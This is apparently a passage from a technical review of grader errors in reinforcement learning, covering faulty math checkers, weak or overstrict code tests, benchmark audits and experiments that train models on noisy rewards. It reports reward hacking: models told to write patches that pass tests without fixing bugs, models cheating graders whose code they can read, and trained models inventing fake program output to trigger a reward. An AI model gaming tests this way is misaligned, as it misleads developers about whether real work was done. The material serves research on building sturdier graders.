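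*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. One of those studies found that at least 99 per cent of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers.

### Why 1/2 and 0.5 may not match

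A grader that compares text will reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". A better grader converts both to numbers or uses algebra software to test whether they are equal. But it must first find the answer in the model's response and interpret the notation, and either step can fail.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested graders without needing anyone to judge the answers. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly an error. Four configurations of widely used checkers gave very different results:

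| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) | 79.9% |
| Text match, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% |
| Text clean-up rules from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |

The first two rows show the same software library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Most of their errors did not involve difficult mathematics. A full stop after a correct expression could cause a rejection, and spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the errors in the LaTeX setting. Even the checker with the highest score rejected a quarter of the rewrites that tested fractions against decimals.

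The three-stage checker never rejected a rewrite it could process, but it returned no result for 12.7 per cent of the rewrites. Training software that scores a crash as 0 would treat those answers as wrong. The checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allows a difference of 0.01 per cent. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

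These percentages don't measure how often the checkers fail in training. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and a model may make such changes more or less often than that. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four rows don't cover exactly the same rewrites.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-weight model attempt more than 250,000 problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but were rejected by a rule-based checker. Two larger language models then judged each answer, and both considered 87,000 of them (38.5 per cent) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the models on 199. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an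 interval written as an inequality.

The 38.5 per cent is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes this error as affecting over 38 per cent of the model's responses. With four attempts at each of 250,000 problems, the 87,000 errors would be less than 9 per cent of all responses. The true number of false negatives may be higher, because the check on 200 answers can't reveal correct answers that the two models failed to recognise.

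The stored answer can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A test suite checks only some of the inputs a program could receive, so one way to audit it is to add tests and see which accepted programs now fail. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass@*k* scores fell by as much as 19 to 29 per cent when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. They also cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a similar collection, accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. When the researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong. The added tests had mistakes too, so an auditor can't assume that the stricter of two graders is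 right.

Another approach is to write wrong programs on purpose. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 received the problem description, the tests a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference repair. It then wrote up to three patches (changes to the code) meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

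In the first version of the study, the attacker succeeded on 14 tasks, or 28.6 per cent, which later papers quote as 28.5 per cent. On three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct repair, which the attacker had reproduced while claiming to cheat, so Rajan lowered the rate to 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. To find such cases, Rajan ran each patch and the reference repair on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. A patch that gives a different result may still be a valid alternative, so Rajan also counted the tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the problem description covers.

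| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Different on an input in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were identical in all three rows, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the reference repair. Rajan also didn't choose the tasks at random, but took the first 50 in the dataset and dropped one whose reference repair failed. The remaining 49 came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

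Deliberate attacks show that a wrong patch can pass. To find how often this happens when a model is trying to solve the task, Rajan examined rollouts that had passed their tests and that developers had then used for supervised fine-tuning. In a sample of 873 from SWE-smith, 19.4 per cent gave a different result from the reference on a case in the problem description. Many of the differences were harmless, such as the order of items in a list, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 per cent of the sample to be wrong repairs. The share judged wrong was 5.4 per cent for R2E-Gym and 2.3 per cent for a newer NVIDIA collection. No person checked these judgements, and a second model judged more of the SWE-smith cases to be wrong.

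### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks were mainly about the opposite error. The company assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 of those 500 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them.

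In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests come from a change that fixed three.

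The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make a problem harder to pass, so this selection should contain an unusually large share of them. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed. If the other 362 problems, which the engineers did not review, had no such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16 per cent.

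A model can still pass a test like this if it remembers the original code, so the grader rewards memory more than programming skill. On one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks), while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent).

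Unlike the 59.4 per cent, this is an estimate for the whole public set. It could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It also counts both tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept incorrect ones. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since its models' scores look better if their remaining failures are due to faults in the benchmark.

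Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the same 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66 per cent). That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30 per cent. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as restricting a script to the relevant tests so that it didn't run out of memory. The 480 also include 141 tasks whose tests required something the instruction left out.

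### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. But someone first has to translate the problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check the translation.

Suppose the problem is to prove that a positive whole number whose square is 4 must be 2. If the translator leaves out "positive", the statement is false because −2 also has a square of 4. No proof exists, so every rollout earns 0. If the translator requires the number to be both greater and less than zero, no number qualifies, and a model can prove any claim about such a number, including that it equals 7. The kernel would therefore accept a proof that it equals 2, and the model would earn the full reward without solving the original problem.

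Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman found 4,833 possible faults in five Lean benchmarks. Only 398 were mechanically proven, so the total can't be turned into an error rate. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that automatically translates a model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5 per cent were wrong.

### Repairing a grader without breaking it

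It is hard to make a grader stricter without also making it reject correct work. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches from the SWE-bench Verified attack. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) failed on the reference repair. A second model judged whether each test blocked its target. According to its judgements, the tests fixed seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but when Rajan ran them, he found that they had fixed only one.

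For SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues mostly corrected the instructions and the grading software instead. In one task, models followed the instruction and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instruction states that the program must remove the suffix. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then did a blind solve, which means writing a solution from the new instruction alone. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the tests, which showed that the instruction contained enough information. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

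A blind solve can't show that the tests reject wrong solutions. The team removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but in general didn't write new tests. When Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, 23 accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches added a security option that blocked only the two inputs in the tests.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated finding and fixing flaws in graders for command-line tasks and other agent environments. They wanted to know whether a weaker model could prepare graders for stronger models that don't exist yet. Their method first moves grading to a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task asks the agent to produce. One model then reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model changes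 the grader to block that method, and the first model tries again.

Every change has to pass three checks. A reviewer rejects changes that alter what the task requires. The software replays legitimate solutions collected earlier, all of which must still pass. Finally, a model that has not seen the grader or the reference solution attempts the task from scratch, to test whether a solver can still find a legitimate solution.

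The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They then measured how often three stronger models succeeded when told to cheat, and how often the same models solved the tasks honestly. The table gives success rates per attempt before and after hardening.

| Model | Cheating, grader hidden | Cheating, grader's code visible | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|
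| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Hardening blocked most attacks by models that couldn't see the grader, with little effect on honest work. Models that could read the grader's code still cheated successfully in 40 to 63 per cent of attempts. In a simpler version with a single round of repair, Claude Opus 5 solved the task honestly in 93.8 per cent of attempts with checks on each change and 83.0 per cent without them.

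Luna could already solve all 102 tasks, and the team had legitimate solutions to replay for them. The results therefore don't show that a weaker model can harden a task it can't solve, the situation a laboratory would face with its hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which attempts, including its own, counted as cheating, so its mistakes would affect the attack rates.

### What a fixed set of outputs can't show

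Most of these audits examine outputs from a model that isn't being trained against the grader. During training, the model's outputs shift towards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose one date-parser rollout in 1,000 uses the special case for the year 2000, which passes the tests without fixing the bug. An audit of 200 rollouts would miss it 82 per cent of the time. Training generates far more rollouts, and whenever one that uses the shortcut passes while others in its group fail, the update makes the shortcut more likely.

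*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories during a large reinforcement learning run. The team audited its environments before training and throughout the run. Some of the fixes were to published collections, including one that returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback and another that left the original repair in the project's history. The 305 fixes cover broken tasks as well as loopholes, so they aren't a count of shortcuts that the model used.

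Training scores don't reliably reveal false positives, because a wrong answer that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect these errors, so someone has to check the correctness of at least some outputs by other means. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of fixed outputs underestimate how often a model in training produces wrong answers that its grader accepts, but they found no study that had measured this directly.

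## Experiments that train on faulty graders

To find out how a grader's errors affect training, researchers take a task with a reliable grader, add errors of a known kind to its scores and train a model on the altered scores. They then test the trained model with the original grader.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, as when software flips 10 per cent of all scores at random. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a particular word. The model can't influence random errors, so their rate stays the same throughout training. But it can learn to write or avoid a particular word, so a systematic error may become more or less common during training.

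### How much of the signal survives random errors

Suppose a grader accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 30 per cent of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. If FP is the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate, the difference is

*J* = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

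and the average reward for any answer is

expected reward = FP + *J* × true reward

where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term, FP, is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training software subtracts a baseline. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by *J*.

This holds for the one-weight model from the theory section, which succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With a perfect grader its policy gradient was 0.1875. With the faulty one it is 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.1125, which is 60 per cent of 0.1875. The faulty grader accepts 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 25 per cent of the rollouts, the same share as a perfect grader, so a developer who watched only that share would not notice the errors.

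GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to calculate how the probability of a wrong answer, *p*, changes over time:

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear, and random errors only slow this down. If *J* is zero, as when the grader decides by coin toss, the model neither improves nor gets worse on average. If *J* is below zero, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse. The calculation assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly, that training lasts long enough and that the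 error rates never change.

### At the same J, false positives cost more

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped test results at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
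|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show that the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

Of the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, the score is 1.4 points higher for the grader that made only false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar difference for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 per cent after training on correct rewards, 47.8 with 10 per cent false negatives and 46.8 with 10 per cent false positives. Each figure is an average of three runs.

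The division by σ may explain part of this. At a success rate of 13 per cent, the grader with 70 per cent false negatives accepts only about 4 per cent of rollouts, while the one with 70 per cent false positives accepts about 74 per cent. Rewards vary less when nearly all of them are 0, so the false-negative grader has a smaller σ and a larger *J*/σ (1.55 against 0.68). In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, most of that difference disappears because 73 per cent of the false-negative grader's groups contain no accepted rollout. Its average update is still about a quarter larger.

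Once the model succeeds more than half the time, the grader with false positives is the better one by the same formula. Rad and colleagues calculate that late in training, wrong answers decline in proportion to 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/*t* if there are some. They cite this in support of their experimental result, but it conflicts with that result, since the grader without false negatives produced the worse model. False positives may therefore do more harm on hard problems than on easy ones, but neither experiment tested this.

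### Training with 40 per cent of the rewards flipped

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO. For a random 40 per cent of the questions, they flipped the reward of every answer, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1, which gives a *J* of 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. When they flipped the rewards for 50 per cent of the questions, which makes *J* zero, training failed.

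Flipping every grade in a group does less damage than one might expect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that in GRPO this reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If each group has a chance *f* of being flipped, the average advantage is (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f* times the correct one, which is a fifth of it when *f* is 40 per cent. A group whose grades are all the same has no effect on the weights, whether or not it is flipped.

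Plesner and colleagues found that flipping rewards for individual rollouts did more harm than flipping them for whole groups, whereas Lv and colleagues argued that it would matter even less. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The best validation score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 when they flipped 10 per cent of whole groups, and 0.864 when they flipped 10 per cent of individual rollouts. The gap was similar for GLM4-9B. Its size is uncertain because the figures for individual flips come from only one or two runs per model.

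A group of eight correct answers shows why individual flips can do more harm. With correct rewards, every advantage is zero. If each reward has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, there is a 57 per cent chance that the rewards will differ within the group. If exactly one reward flips, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These false differences cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. Both kinds of flip have the same *J*, so *J* alone doesn't determine the outcome, even when errors are random.

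The 72 per cent is also poorer evidence of learning from a weak signal than it seems. Lv and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it peaked at 70.2 per cent. Its score later fell because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Much of the improvement on this test needed no information about which answers were right, as with the spurious rewards that Shao and colleagues tested on a related Qwen model.

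Models from other families may tolerate far fewer flipped rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30 per cent of questions had flipped rewards. *J* was then 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen learned well, and the theory predicts slower learning at that value rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

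A grader that checks the wrong thing can reduce the gains from training more than one that makes random errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two with a small model and school-level word problems. With 10 per cent of rewards flipped, two runs achieved 91 and 106 per cent of the gain from correct rewards. When the grader checked only the format of the answer, they achieved 30 and 16 per cent.

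### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on such errors. Their tasks were sums of three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited sums like these and check the answers exactly, so every training question was new and the researchers always knew the true success rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 steps, using 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question.

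They added one kind of error at a time, then tested each trained model on 500 new sums, checking the answers exactly. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo scored 16.2% at the sampling settings used in training.

| Error added to the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
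| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

In the mildest outcome, which Egashira and colleagues call "delay", the model learns more slowly but its final performance is close to normal. Random errors mostly caused delay, and so did systematic false negatives. When the grader rejected answers with the LaTeX bracket, the models stopped using the bracket and then improved as usual. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified them as English.

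In a plateau, the model improves but stops well short of normal performance. When the grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value, the false-positive rate was close to 100 per cent by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned 1, so rewards no longer varied within groups and training stopped pushing the model towards more exact answers. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The model put the word at the start of mostly sound calculations and earned the full reward even when the result was wrong. With 16 attempts per question, Qwen still solved 90.0 per cent of the sums, against 91.0 after normal training, so it could still do them, but less reliably.

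Rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse. The models wrote what looked like a Python program, although they had no way to run it, and made up its output rather than simply adding the word to a correct calculation. This always earned the reward, so training replaced working arithmetic with invented numbers.

The theory for random errors, which is based on *J*, can't explain the collapse. A grader that only adds false positives never rejects a correct answer, so *J* can't fall below zero, and the theory predicts either learning or stagnation. It fails here because the errors favour one way of answering, which training then makes more common.

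The grader's initial error rate was also a poor guide to the results of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range around the true value, so that only errors on one side earned the reward, and got worse results than with the full range. The stricter grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but it rewarded the models for consistently guessing too high or too low.

The same patterns appeared in three repeated runs, with two other training methods, and in a shorter run with OLMo3-32B. They didn't all appear in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Because it never wrote "python" during training, that faulty grader did it no harm. The approximate grader had only caused plateaus in the other models, but most versions of it made this model collapse.

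### Why some triggers spread

To predict which triggers would do harm, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of each phrase before training: its frequency in the model's responses and its conditional advantage. To calculate the conditional advantage, they computed each rollout's advantage with the correct grader, then averaged it over the rollouts that contained the phrase. The result is positive if the phrase tends to accompany correct answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones.

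They then trained OLMo dozens of times, each time with a grader that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
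| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase comes from the instruction. Responses that contained it were often copies of the instruction, and after training the model repeated it endlessly instead of answering. The second and third phrases appear in sound calculations, so they became more common along with correct answers, which caused the model's performance to plateau. The fourth was rare and tended to appear alongside mistakes. It disappeared, and training went almost normally.

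A rare trigger can fade even though the grader always rewards it, perhaps because correct answers also earn reward. A rollout with the trigger gets a reward of 1, which is 0.8 above the average when the average is 0.2, but only 0.1 above it when the average is 0.9. If the model learns to add before the trigger becomes common, the average rises and the trigger loses most of its advantage.

The same reasoning fits the runs in which the grader rewarded "python" only some of the time. When it did so half the time, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was almost normal. Invented output then received about 0.5 on average, while a correct calculation received 1, so training made the trigger less likely once the average reward was above 0.5. When the grader rewarded "python" 80 per cent of the time, Qwen's success rate fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended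 below normal.

Gupta and Joshi instead write that the trigger rewarded half the time failed because its conditional advantage was too low. But Egashira and colleagues calculated conditional advantage with the correct grader, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger. The relevant quantity is the advantage calculated with the faulty grader.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

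Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. They argue that the structure determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how much is lost within each of those outcomes. The arithmetic experiments strongly support this. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting the few that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points.

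Several results fit less well. Llama collapsed under random flips, which should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may have come from leaving clipping out of their training set-up, since restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. In the arithmetic experiments, a 50 per cent rate of random false negatives left OLMo 13.5 points below normal, and it is unclear whether longer training would have closed the gap.

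The "python" runs are also evidence against the strict version of the claim. They used the same trigger and differed only in how often it was rewarded, yet the outcomes ranged from collapse to nearly normal. This rate can therefore determine the kind of outcome as well as its severity.

Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. A model can't trigger the resulting grading errors at will, because they depend on the question, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks still fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. The drop was 1.5 points at 10 per cent and 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

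Systematic false positives can also be harmless. In a study by Zhang, incomplete tests for short programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi allow for this by limiting their warning to exploitable errors, those whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. This makes the warning less likely to be wrong but also less useful, because a developer may not know whether an error is exploitable until the model has exploited it.

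The claim also rests on a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Remedies for different errors

A developer who knows the rates of random errors can reverse the formula for expected reward. The corrected reward is (reward − FP)/*J*. With 10 per cent false positives and 30 per cent false negatives, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1, and wrong ones average 0. The correction makes updates noisier, especially when *J* is small. At a *J* of 0.1, it multiplies every difference in reward by ten.

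In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. Either correction has to be applied after GRPO's normalization. If it were applied before, the normalization would cancel it, because subtracting one constant from all rewards and dividing them by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Egashira and colleagues remark that the correction is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

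Gupta and Joshi report that the second method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the added false negatives depended on the answer's format. Cai and colleagues' corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from real graders. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong reference answers, the second method failed even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on a false positive that the model can learn to trigger.

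A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model, limits the damage from a misleading grader but can't make the grader informative. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with the penalty, the model's success rate settles between the reference model's rate and the extreme it would otherwise reach. This prevents total collapse when *J* is below zero, but it also keeps the model from reaching full accuracy when *J* is above zero, so longer training alone wouldn't make up for random errors. They didn't use the penalty in their own experiments.

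Combining graders can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. A language model then regrades only the rejected answers, rejecting 20 per cent of the correct ones and accepting 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the two graders' errors are independent, the pair rejects 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of correct answers and accepts 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 6 per cent of wrong ones. *J* rises from 0.89 to 0.92, but the second grader may have added false positives that the model being trained can learn to trigger.

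Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small model that rechecks mathematics answers the first grader has rejected, so an answer passes if either grader accepts it. TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent slower, but the researchers didn't report its false-positive rate. Requiring both graders to accept an answer would instead reduce false positives and increase false negatives.

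Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct grader on some training steps when the model could trigger the faulty grader's errors. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This approach requires a reliable grader, and a developer may be using a faulty one because a reliable one costs too much.

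### How natural errors differ from injected ones

Researchers who inject an error into a grader know what triggers it and can measure the true success rate at every step. A developer with a real grader usually knows neither. Conditional advantage helps predict which triggers are dangerous, but calculating it also requires a correct grader.

Natural grader errors are also less independent than random flips. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined 24,998 groups of eight real rollouts. They report a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's failures within a group, where 0 means independent and 1 means that all eight always share the same error. Part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question. Plesner and colleagues injected errors into whole groups, so those errors were correlated too, but they drew new errors each time a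 question came up. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, stays wrong every time, so the model can learn it.

Injected errors add to any errors the grader already makes, which can distort the experiment. When Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false references, 16.4 per cent turned out to be correct. They argue that earlier reports of successful training on completely wrong data were mistaken because some of that data was correct.

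Real graders may also have several faults, and their combined effect is hard to predict from each fault alone. Egashira and colleagues combined the reward for "Certainly" with the rejection of English responses, with the rejection taking priority. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely with the same grader.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single answers to mathematics or short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of grader errors on long tasks with tools, where a model can look for the tests or change the files the grader reads.

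## Comparisons of graders for work without an exact answer

Researchers need a reliable grader before they can inject errors into it, and there usually isn't one for a market report, legal advice or a database design. Two good reports on the same question may differ in length, structure and even recommendations, so no stored answer or set of tests can separate good reports from bad ones. Developers who want to train on such work use an LLM judge, usually with a rubric, or combine a judge with code.

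### A rubric for a short business report

Suppose a company wants a one-page report on whether to renew the lease on one of its shops. The accounts show that the shop earns £70,000 a year before rent. The rent would rise from £50,000 to £80,000, turning a £20,000 profit into a £10,000 loss.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used four kinds of criterion: essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid (0.9). A rubric for the lease report with those weights might look like this:

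| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| States the profit or loss at the new rent | 1.0 | yes | wrong figure |
| Names the main risks | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Discusses at least two alternatives | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Sets out next steps with dates | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids invented sales forecasts | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Report A advises the company to give up the shop because it would lose £10,000 a year. Report B advises it to renew the lease because the shop would make £20,000 a year, but that figure ignores the rent increase. Report B also has a tidy list of options and a timetable.

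The judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ *w* *c* / Σ *w*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. Report A gets 3.6/4.6 = 0.78. If the judge notices the wrong figure, report B also gets 3.6/4.6, so the reward doesn't favor report A, even though it is the sound one. If the judge sees a profit figure and doesn't check it, report B gets the full reward of 1.

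A better judge would correct the second result but would not break the tie. To do that, the builder would have to add a criterion that the recommendation must follow from the figures, and might not think to add it before seeing a report like B.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that ordinary RLVR is a special case of this formula. Its only criterion is that the answer matches the stored one or passes the tests.

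### Rubrics compared with a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses. The best method gave the judge the rubric but let it choose one overall rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this method scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings given without a rubric.

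A separate experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back for testing, compared more of the alternatives:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

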